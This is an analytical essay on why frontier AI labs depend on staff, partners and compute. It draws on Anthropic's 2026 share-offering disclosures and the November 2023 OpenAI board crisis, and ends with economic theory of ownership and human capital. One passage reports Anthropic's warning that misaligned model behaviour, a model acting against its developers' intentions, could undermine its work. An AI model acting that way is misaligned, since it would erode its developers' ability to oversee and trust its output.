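# Why frontier AI labs can break apart: dependence on staff, partners and compute

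## What a frontier AI lab owns, hires and rents

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the best current level of ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Every lab has a board or an owner with the legal power to dismiss its leaders and set its course. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used this power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within five days. This section describes what a board or owner would control if it won a dispute over who runs the lab.

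A lab owns some of what it needs, hires some and rents the rest. Its compute is the chips, data centres and electricity it uses to train and run models. Its weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run that model.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers an unusually full view of one lab's inputs because it had to disclose them to investors before selling shares to the public. The public disclosures began with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of 26 October. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

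| Input | Who holds it in law | Can it leave or be withdrawn? | How fast it loses value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The lab | No, though a thief can copy them | Within months, as better models appear |
| Code | The lab | No, though a thief can copy it | Slowly, if someone maintains it |
| Data | The lab in part; authors, publishers and users keep rights over the rest | Licences can end, and courts can restrict use | Slowly for most text |
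| Brand | The lab | The name stays; goodwill can follow a founder | Slowly, except in a scandal |
| Cash | The lab | Staff cannot take it; suppliers and lenders have claims on it | Hardly at all, but the lab's commitments use it up |
| Customer contracts | The lab and the customer, often with a cloud company in between | Yes: customers can cut their use | Within weeks or months, if a rival's model is better |
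| Researchers' knowledge | The researchers, apart from the lab's trade secrets | Yes: any researcher can resign | At once for the lab that loses the person; a rival can use it |
| Compute | Mostly suppliers; the lab has a contractual right to use it | Yes, on the contract's terms | Over years for the chips; access stops when the contract does |

Only the rate for weights has published figures behind it. The others are estimates.

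### Weights and code

Weights are the easiest of these assets for a board to keep, because they are files on servers and a board that wins a dispute can change who has access to them the same day. The main threat is theft. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that states, or insiders with access to its systems, could obtain information about its models, and that someone might seek a job there under a false identity to do so, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A lab whose weights are copied loses its exclusive hold on the model but can still sell it.

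A model's weights lose more value as newer models come out. The research institute Epoch AI puts open models, whose weights anyone may download, only about four months behind closed ones such as Claude, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This figure compares two groups of models and doesn't measure how long any single model stays the best, but it suggests a rough upper limit. About four months after a lab releases the best model in the world, customers can expect to download something similar, and a paid rival may have overtaken it sooner. A board that holds the weights but cannot train a successor can therefore sell its model at a premium for perhaps a few months.

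Anthropic's sales fit this picture. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. That share is partly a result of Anthropic's own releases, since customers move to each new Claude model and some would have stayed with the old one if it hadn't been replaced. The third quarter of 2026 is stronger evidence, because revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to about 45% even though Anthropic was still releasing models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) connects the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to those of OpenAI and others, but also mentions claims that demand dips at that time of year. Revenue was still growing quickly, but a lab that had stopped releasing models altogether would presumably have done worse.

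Code ages more slowly, provided that someone maintains it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research. A board that kept the weights and the compute might therefore be able to keep much of the code working with fewer engineers than in 2023. But Anthropic also warned investors that as it relies more on Claude, it could lose sight of parts of its own operations, and that misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developers' intentions) could undermine the work. If fewer people understand the system, the lab also loses more when one of them leaves.

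### Data, brand, customers and cash

A change of management has little effect on a lab's data. The lab owns what its staff and contractors write for training. It licenses other material or takes it from the public web, and it holds users' conversations under privacy terms. Threats to its use of this data come mostly from outside the lab. Anthropic lists copyright disputes over training among its risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

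A lab's brand is less secure than its trademark because the brand can depend on a founder's reputation. Nolan reports that Anthropic's risk factors include the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A board could dismiss a founder like him and keep the company's name, but it could not make customers, recruits or officials trust his successor.

Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much people use its models, so customers can spend less without ending their contracts. Almost half of its revenue in the first six months of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Some of its largest customers, including Meta and Microsoft, have been urging their staff to switch to tools developed in-house. Politics can also drive customers away.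 In February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the quarrel could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. A leadership dispute would give customers another reason to leave.

A lab keeps its cash when employees leave, but Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it holds. At the end of September 2026 it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its promised purchases and lease payments, almost all of them for computing capacity and the infrastructure behind it, came to about $895.4 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s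 S-1* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments, not included in that total, under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. The September cash and short-term investments would cover the $69.8 billion due within twelve months almost twice over, but only about a seventh of the $895.4 billion.

Whoever wins control of such a lab takes on its obligations as well as its money. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue varies with use, which could strain its liquidity if growth slows. If a dispute drove customers away, the company would still owe most of its bills.

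### Researchers' knowledge and compute

Neither of the two remaining inputs belongs to the lab in the way that its weights do.

Researchers know things that are seldom written down, such as which experiments failed and why, how to rescue an unstable training run, and which of ten plausible ideas deserves a month of expensive computing time. Trade-secret law lets a lab sue a researcher who leaves with its files, but the lab cannot use it to make the researcher stay or to erase what they have learned. A researcher who joins a rival can also strengthen that lab while weakening the one they left.

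AI may make labs less dependent on their researchers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means getting its models to improve their successors. If that succeeds, weights and compute could replace some of the researchers, and a board facing resignations would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's board was in 2023. The lab would also depend more on whoever supplies its compute.

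Anthropic's compute suppliers include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, a chip designer. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. A signed contract binds the supplier even if the lab's board changes, unless its terms allow an exit. Staff may resign within days if a founder is dismissed, so compute is more stable than staff in the short term. Suppliers have more influence over a period of years, because the lab will need new and larger contracts to train new models.

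### Independent labs and divisions

How much a lab has to rent depends largely on whether it is independent, meaning that it is its own company. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent, and Anthropic remains so after its listing, although large technology firms own parts of it. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, also counts as an independent frontier lab if its models are considered close enough to the frontier.

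Google DeepMind and Meta's AI operation are divisions of larger firms. Elon Musk founded xAI as a separate company, but SpaceX now owns it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models, though it is debatable whether those are at the frontier.

When leaders quarrel inside an AI lab that is a division of a larger company, the parent can replace the lab's head and still have its data centres and its revenue from other businesses. Anthropic is independent and draws "substantially all of our revenue" from AI, according to its prospectus, as quoted by Yeni Şafak. It also rents compute from SpaceX, which owns a rival lab. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion, over terms extending into 2029, to use Nvidia chips at SpaceX's AI business, according to Hindustan Times.

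A lab that is a division of a larger company has more secure access to compute and cash than an independent lab, but it is no better able to keep knowledge, because a researcher at Google DeepMind can resign as freely as one at OpenAI. The gap in compute may also narrow. Under an initiative called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic is starting to buy its own chips and install them in rented data centres.

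Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It tells investors that it must balance this against their financial interests and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Special classes of shares determine who chooses the directors. The PBC form gives those directors wider grounds for their decisions, including dismissing a chief executive, but no power to keep an employee who wants to leave.

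### Fracture, and two versions of the claim

Fracture is the loss of a large part of a lab's staff, usually to a rival or a new company, after a dispute over its leadership or direction. Ordinary turnover is slower and has different causes. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees. If 450 of them left over a year, for better pay or to found start-ups, the company could replace them, and the remaining staff could teach the newcomers. If the same 450 left in one week over the dismissal of a chief executive, and they included most of the people who run large training jobs, the lab might have to postpone its next model, even with nine-tenths of its staff still in place. No exact number of departures separates fracture from turnover, because who leaves matters as much as how many.

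Fracture differs from financial failure, in which a lab cannot pay what it owes and staff may leave because it is going under. A lab with plenty of money can still fracture. Fracture can also lead to financial failure, because a lab that loses its researchers may then lose its customers and be unable to meet its fixed costs.

The strong version of the claim that frontier labs are fragile is that legal control of a lab is nearly worthless without its staff and compute. The weak version is that control without them is worth much less than control of the intact lab.

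Anthropic's accounts count against the strong form, since $131.8 billion is far from nothing. A defender of the strong form could reply that the money comes with obligations almost seven times as large. That reply is weaker if the winner could shed the obligations, which it might be able to do. Compute is scarce enough that Anthropic has struggled to secure what it needs, so another lab might want to take over the leases, if the contracts permit a transfer.

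Some arithmetic supports the weak form. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal. The September cash comes to 12% of that. Adding all $107.3 billion from the public offering and a private placement with technology companies brings the total to a little over a fifth. Most of the rest is what investors expect the lab to earn in future, which requires new models and the people and machines to make them. We can't tell from a share price how much of this a replacement team could rebuild, or how quickly.

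The two forms also predict different behaviour in a crisis. If the strong form is right, a board facing mass resignations has almost nothing to bargain with and should give way within days. If only the weak form is right, a board willing to accept the losses could let staff leave, hire others and keep a smaller lab that still works. The evidence for deciding between them is limited, and some of it is recent. It consists of what happened at OpenAI in 2023, how other labs fared after founders or whole teams left, what the compute contracts allow, and whether the voting rules labs have since adopted would hold in a dispute.

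## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. By 22 November he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had left the board. The crisis is the best evidence so far of how much control legal power gives a frontier lab's board when most of the staff oppose the directors.

### A board that investors could not remove

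OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a for-profit business under it to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control of everything, including the choice of chief executive. Investors got a claim on profits but no vote. Microsoft, which invested $13 billion from 2019 onwards and supplied OpenAI's compute, had no seat on the board.

OpenAI described the business as "capped-profit" because each investor's return had a ceiling. According to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put Microsoft's ceiling at $92 billion, about seven times its investment, rising 20% a year from 2025. An expert witness put the combined ceiling for all investors at about $275 billion. The nonprofit had full control of the company, but it had only a small share of that sum and would receive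 the remaining profits only after OpenAI had earned more than that.

The founders wanted the directors to be free to put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' interests. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people at most kinds of thinking, benefits all of humanity. Most of the directors were independent of the company, and none of the independent directors held shares in it.

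In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman and president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) were co-founders. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors, in this case four, to remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting.

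Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had not thought removing him was feasible until several directors left and a majority of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". The independent directors, probably at D'Angelo's suggestion, then asked Sutskever for evidence. He gave them a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

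Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

### From Friday to Wednesday

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, at about noon in San Francisco. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job, but gave no examples. The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though they expected him to stay on as president. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only a minute beforehand, according to Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024).

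Brockman resigned that afternoon. So did three senior researchers: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor.

By Saturday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers preparing the paperwork for a new company that Altman and anyone who followed him could join. Altman's allies and several investors were pressing the board to take him back, and the directors discussed doing so.

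Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call on the Saturday or Sunday with Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He recalled that the Anthropic side was excited but raised practical obstacles, which he could not name, and that the talks ended quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

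Toner disputed this in a public post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, writing that she had not made the call happen and that Sutskever was wrong to remember the other directors as supporting a merger. Lopatto (2026) reported that the merger came up again at the trial, along with the possibility of Dario Amodei becoming OpenAI's chief executive, and that Toner said she had thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". On either account, the board was discussing a rival's leaders as replacements within about two days of announcing that Murati would ensure "a seamless transition".

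On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. By then Murati was trying to bring them back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, after at least one other candidate had reportedly turned the job down. In response, dozens of employees announced they were resigning.

By Monday morning Nadella had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, and that their colleagues could join them. Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor were to join Microsoft too. The business software company Salesforce made its own offer to OpenAI's researchers.

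The staff letter appeared the same day. Its signatories threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board stepped down. Search Engine Journal (2023) first reported that a majority of employees wanted the board to resign, and later put the number at 745 of 770, or 97%. Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

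Altman's dismissal also endangered a tender offer, an arranged sale in which employees of a private company can sell shares to investors. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's return allowed the sale to proceed.

Shear was interim CEO for two days. He threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to reinstate Altman, and he returned as CEO the next day.

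Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation. Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer. In a message published by OpenAI, Altman told the staff that "we didn't lose a single employee" and that the three researchers who had resigned on the Friday had rejoined.

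### The investigation and the trial

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of their findings but not the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary came out.

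WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. These findings call for some caution because WilmerHale's client was a board created by the deal that reinstated Altman. However, Sutskever, who had no obvious reason to defend the investigation, testified that he knew of nothing to make him doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it.

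In May 2024, Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the board, including the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and of giving it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out in 2022, later supported part of this account. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with it (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). If Altman misinformed the directors about safety, WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety is less clear than it looks.

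Most of the sworn evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, in which most of the main participants testified. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now runs a rival lab, accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, and Microsoft of helping them. The jury rejected his claims on 18 May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*) because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle why the board gave way.

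Nearly all the witnesses had interests to protect. Sutskever owned about $7 billion of OpenAI by the time of the trial, according to CTech. Nadella's company, Microsoft, was a defendant, and Murati had left to found a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. Still, all three feared that OpenAI would break up. Murati testified that it was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever said he had changed sides because otherwise "the company would be destroyed". Nadella worried that employees would leave en masse. But all three also ended up supporting Altman's return, which gave them a reason to remember the alternative as disastrous.

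### Did staff and Microsoft hold the real power?

One explanation of the board's defeat is that its legal authority counted for little because the staff could leave for jobs at Microsoft. Economists would say the staff had a strong outside option. An outside option is what a person or firm would get if the present relationship ended.

Toner said that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and all the other employees "changed the calculus for us", as Luciano-Adams reported. In her view, it made the staff's threats to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Her testimony is the best evidence for the effect of Microsoft's offer, because she was on the losing side and had opposed Altman throughout.

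In an earlier exchange, after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in substance, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. A director who holds that view is unlikely to be swayed by warnings that the company will collapse.

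But Microsoft's offer meant that if OpenAI collapsed, its researchers could continue their work at Microsoft without oversight from a nonprofit board. This reading goes a little beyond what Toner said, but it explains why the board gave way even though it was unusually willing to lose the company.

Nadella's role in choosing the new board also supports this explanation. He acknowledged messages in which he vetoed some proposed directors and approved others. Taylor testified that the outgoing board had formally appointed its successors. Both accounts can be true because the old directors still had to make the appointments, even though they could no longer choose freely.

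If staff and Microsoft held the real power, a better-prepared board would probably have lost too. It might have won better terms, or foreseen that it would lose and left Altman in place.

The timing fits this view poorly, at least for Microsoft's role. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. The offer made the revolt more dangerous but did not start it. The board also did not surrender completely. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Altman was off the board for more than three months and had to accept an investigation.

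### Did the board fail to prepare and explain itself?

Another view is that the board had enough power to replace Altman but used it badly. Much of the evidence for this comes from the board members who fired him.

Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. According to Lopatto, Toner confirmed in her testimony that the directors had not given Altman or Brockman a chance to explain their side, pulled their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers. WilmerHale similarly found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without warning the people whose support it would need.

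The evidence against Altman was also weaker than the memo's 52 pages might suggest. The memo named several people who could confirm or correct its claims, but Sutskever had not spoken to those he was asked about, and he knew of no director who had. When a lawyer asked why not, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." One section concerned whether Altman had lied about the need for a safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had believed Murati's account but admitted he did not know whether the review had taken place. He said the episode had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

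The directors misjudged the staff as well. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal.

Murati's behaviour is probably the strongest evidence for this explanation. She thought Altman was not always honest with her, and she had provided the screenshots, so the board could reasonably have hoped for her support. But she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She also said that they had not followed a trustworthy process, according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. Shear, whom the directors chose themselves, also wanted evidence they had not given him. Nadella could not get a clear answer either and called the board's conduct "amateur city".

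All three could have calmed the staff, but the board gave none of them a reason to. Toner has said that Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out, without realising that her own choice would decide them, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. If that is right, the board's best chance came before the Friday, and it lost that chance by appointing Murati without making sure that she would stand by the decision.

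This explanation is more hopeful for boards. A better-prepared board would have checked the claims with witnesses, secured a successor's public support, briefed Microsoft and given employees concrete reasons on the first day. Some staff would still have left with Altman, but many might have waited to see how the new leadership performed.

However, every witness the directors interviewed and every partner they briefed would have made a leak more likely. The plan needed all four votes, and Sutskever believed that Altman would stop it if he heard of it. The directors might have reduced this risk by briefly suspending Altman while an outside firm investigated, but a suspension could have set off a similar revolt. A fuller explanation might not have persuaded the staff either, because much of the case rested on the account of one executive, who did not want Altman dismissed.

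### Were employees protecting their shares?

The third explanation is that employees wanted Altman back because his dismissal threatened their money. The best evidence is the tender offer, which was about to let employees sell shares at an $86 billion valuation when the dismissal put it at risk.

Early employees could have enormous sums at stake. Sutskever's holding was worth about $5 billion by November 2025, although OpenAI's value had risen roughly tenfold by spring 2026. Shares in a private company are hard to sell outside an organised sale, so an employee who missed the tender offer could not count on another one soon.

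Sutskever testified that, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he was not concerned about losing his equity. His lawyer stopped him from saying what it had been worth. His answer is of limited use, because few people would admit under oath to changing sides for money, and a co-founder is not a typical employee. But his conduct fits it to some degree. He had started the process that put his own shares at risk, so money was evidently not his only consideration.

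This explanation is hard to test because Altman's return served several motives, and the signatures do not show which ones employees had. An employee who cared only about the research, or about colleagues, had as much reason to stop a collapse as one who cared only about the tender offer. Some may also have signed out of fear. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had been afraid of retaliation if they did not support Altman.

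If employees were motivated mainly by money, a board could in principle wait until the share sale had closed before replacing the chief executive, or get the buyer to promise to go ahead under a new one. But a buyer might refuse, since investors were paying partly for Altman, and employees who have just sold shares can afford to resign. A board worried about departures might therefore prefer to act while staff still have a lot to lose, provided it can convince them that the shares will hold their value without the departing leader.

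Poor preparation is the best supported of the three explanations, because two of the directors who took part in the dismissal confirmed the main facts. It explains why almost nobody influential defended the decision, but not why staff opposition was enough to overturn it, since employees at many companies dislike a change of chief executive but stay. The staff's ability to leave and Microsoft's readiness to hire them are also needed to explain the reversal. The share sale probably added signatures, but there is no sound way to estimate how many.

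### Would the staff have left?

The 745 signatures don't show that 745 people would have left. The letter was a conditional threat, and an employee could sign it in the hope of never having to act on it. If the board stepped down, everyone would keep their jobs, colleagues and shares. Signing also became easier as the list grew. The first few signatories risked annoying their employer, but by the time 700 names were on the letter it was riskier not to sign, especially if Altman returned. The last hundred names are therefore much weaker evidence that people intended to leave than the first hundred.

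Far fewer people resigned than threatened to. Brockman and the three researchers left on the Friday, and dozens of others announced their resignations after Shear's appointment. This is strong evidence that some people were willing to leave, including some OpenAI would have struggled to replace. But the researchers returned within days, so nobody found out whether they would have stayed away for good.

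Leaving OpenAI would have been harder for employees on an H-1B, a US work visa that ties its holder to a sponsoring employer. Reiichiro Nakano, an employee on this visa, was applying for permanent residence and moving his family to the United States. In a post reproduced by Search Engine Journal, he wrote that he and many colleagues in a similar position had signed the letter anyway, and that he was "confident we will be taken care of". Their ability to leave depended heavily on another employer being ready to sponsor them.

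Many of those who left might have gone somewhere other than Microsoft. Murati testified that rivals including Google DeepMind and Musk's AI companies were trying to recruit OpenAI's staff. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* reports that stopping such defections was a key part of her plan to hold the company together, and that she tried to rally employees around Microsoft and Salesforce instead. Nadella similarly said he made his own offer because he did not want recruiters to poach the employees.

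Far fewer than 745 departures would have put the board in serious trouble. If only a quarter of the employees had left, about 190 people, including most of the senior researchers, OpenAI would have struggled to train its next model. The Friday resignations make a loss on that scale plausible. A departure of nearly everyone seems much less likely, because hundreds of people would have had to give up shares in OpenAI and move to a large company that many of them had chosen not to work for. Murati told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that she still thinks OpenAI would probably have broken up if she had not acted.

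### What Microsoft could have supplied

Employees had more reason to take the threat seriously because Microsoft could provide much of what they would need, most importantly compute. Sutskever testified that the difference between having large funding and not having it was "the difference between an ant and a cat", and that without funding "there is no big computer", as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported. Former OpenAI employees starting on their own would have faced this problem at once, whereas Microsoft already ran OpenAI's machines.

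But Microsoft could not simply have given the new team those machines, because OpenAI still had a contract for them. Microsoft would have had to find other capacity while chips were scarce, or wait until OpenAI, with fewer staff, used less. The team would probably have had enough compute to start work quickly, but perhaps not enough to train a successor to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on the original schedule.

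Microsoft's licences gave it a second advantage over any other employer. It had held an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an earlier model, since 2020, as GeekWire recounts, and the 2023 agreement widened its access to OpenAI's technology and gave it exclusive rights to commercialise it. The same agreement let Microsoft place 20 engineers inside OpenAI's operations. Researchers who joined Microsoft could have legally worked with at least some of OpenAI's existing technology, whereas at Google they would have had to leave OpenAI's trade secrets behind. It is less clear whether the licences would have let them use OpenAI's code to train new, competing models.

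Nadella knew Microsoft had this advantage. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said of OpenAI that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Asked about the remark at the trial, he said he had been talking about the technology, and that Microsoft's position would not have disappeared if OpenAI had imploded.

Microsoft could have matched the employees' pay if it was willing to spend enough. Salaries would have been easy to match, but replacing their OpenAI shares would have been expensive. If, for illustration, the 770 employees together held a tenth of OpenAI at the $86 billion valuation, replacing their shares in full would have cost $8.6 billion, or about $11 million per person on average. Microsoft had already invested more than $8.6 billion in OpenAI, and it could have spread the cost over several years by giving the employees Microsoft shares that vested, or became theirs,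 in stages. But those shares were unlikely to multiply in value as OpenAI's might, and Microsoft's existing employees would have noticed the difference in treatment.

Nadella testified that he was trying to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees", and that a mass departure would have been "very bad for OpenAI and for Microsoft". Microsoft's $13 billion investment would have lost much of its value if OpenAI had lost its staff. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff was still credible, because if they were leaving anyway, Microsoft was better off hiring them than losing them to Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Nadella told the jury. Microsoft's shares fell on the news of Altman's dismissal but were at a record high the following Monday, which suggests that investors thought Microsoft could come out of the crisis well.

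If the board had held out, it would have kept the weights of GPT-4, the ChatGPT name and the customer contracts. But Microsoft could sell products built on the same models, and it might soon have employed many of the people able to improve them. The directors could withhold less than a lab's owner normally could, because OpenAI had already licensed so much of its technology to Microsoft, which was also offering to hire its staff.

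The crisis fits, but does not prove, the strong version of the fragility claim, that control is nearly worthless without staff and compute. The board gave way before a mass departure began, so no one learned what a smaller OpenAI would have been worth. The result also depended a good deal on Microsoft's unusual position as investor, compute supplier, licensee and prospective employer. Without such a partner, OpenAI's staff would have had to split up among rivals or raise money for a new company, and the directors would have had more time to win some of them back.

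## Why staff can outweigh owners, and how departures spread

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they gave way because the staff might leave. Economists have studied how an owner and the people who work with its assets divide the value they create together, and why one departure can set off more.

### What an owner can control

No contract covers every situation. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) treated owning an asset as having residual control rights over it, meaning the right to decide how to use it wherever no contract settles the matter. For example, a lab's contract with a cloud company might fix the price and number of chips but leave open who gets the first delivery of a better chip. The cloud company would decide that because it owns the chips.

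These rights affect a negotiation even if nobody uses them, because they determine what each side would have if talks failed. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, applied the idea to employees, who have a reason to do what an owner wants because the owner can shut them out of the assets they need for their work. They also concluded that a person who is indispensable to an asset should own it, since the asset is worth little to anyone else without that person. OpenAI instead gave control to a board, and three of the four votes against Altman came from directors who held no shares and did none of the research.

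An owner cannot buy a person's skill the way it buys a data centre, because the person can always stop working. Economists call human capital "inalienable" for this reason. Hart and Moore (1994) applied this idea to lending in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*. Suppose a company is worth 100 with its founder, but its assets would sell for only 30 without her. If lenders have advanced 60, she can threaten to leave unless they accept less, and they may have to settle for 30. Lenders who foresee this will lend only 30. The founder's skill accounts for most of the company's value, but she cannot pledge it as security. Investors who pay far more for a lab's shares than its cash and equipment would fetch are taking the risk that these lenders refuse.

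If ownership can't secure people, a firm needs some other hold on them. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, Rajan and Zingales (1998) argued that access to a critical resource can work better than ownership. A Chicago Booth summary of their later work gives the example of a brokerage that passes leads to a new broker. At first the firm can easily replace him by giving the leads to someone else. Once he has turned them into loyal clients, he has power over the firm, but he may also depend on its analysts, systems and reputation, so both would lose something if he left.

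Access to large training runs probably works in a similar way at a lab. A new researcher who gets time on the main cluster learns things that few people outside know, and becomes hard to replace. The lab's hold over that researcher depends on whether anyone else can offer a comparable cluster and colleagues.

### The Saatchi & Saatchi split

The advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi is the standard example of owners misjudging this. Maurice and Charles Saatchi founded it in the early 1970s and built it through mergers into the world's largest agency. In 1994, after several years of poor results, US fund managers with 30% of the shares opposed a generous option package for Maurice, the chairman. He left, and several key executives resigned soon afterwards, including one who wrote that the company "has left me."

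The brothers and these executives started a rival agency, M&C Saatchi, in 1995, and it soon won important accounts from the old one. According to Chicago Booth, the original company, later renamed Cordiant, was seriously damaged.

The fund managers had acted within their rights. *The Governance of the New Enterprise*, by Rajan and Zingales, argues that the fund managers' mistake was to treat the agency as a traditional company, whose boundaries are set by the assets it owns. In practice, the agency's most valuable relationships belonged to people who could resign. By the time of the dispute, the directors could do little about this. They would have had to make the agency less dependent on the brothers years earlier, much as a venture capitalist tries to make a start-up less dependent on its founder before it goes public.

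The comparison with a lab is limited because an agency's former executives need only offices, telephones and some working capital to compete almost at once, while researchers need a very large amount of compute to train a frontier model. Rajan and Zingales thought that human capital had gained power partly because finance had become easy to get, which made physical assets less of an advantage. Chips and data centres are scarce enough to return some of that power to whoever controls them. The old agency also stayed in business, so the case supports the weak version of the fragility claim better than the strong one.

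### A bargain over a lab worth 100

An invented example shows how much difference compute can make. A lab and its research team are worth 100 together. If the team leaves, the owners keep the weights, brand, customers and cash, which are worth 20 without the people who could build the next model. The team can join a new sponsor with plenty of compute, where it would be worth 60.

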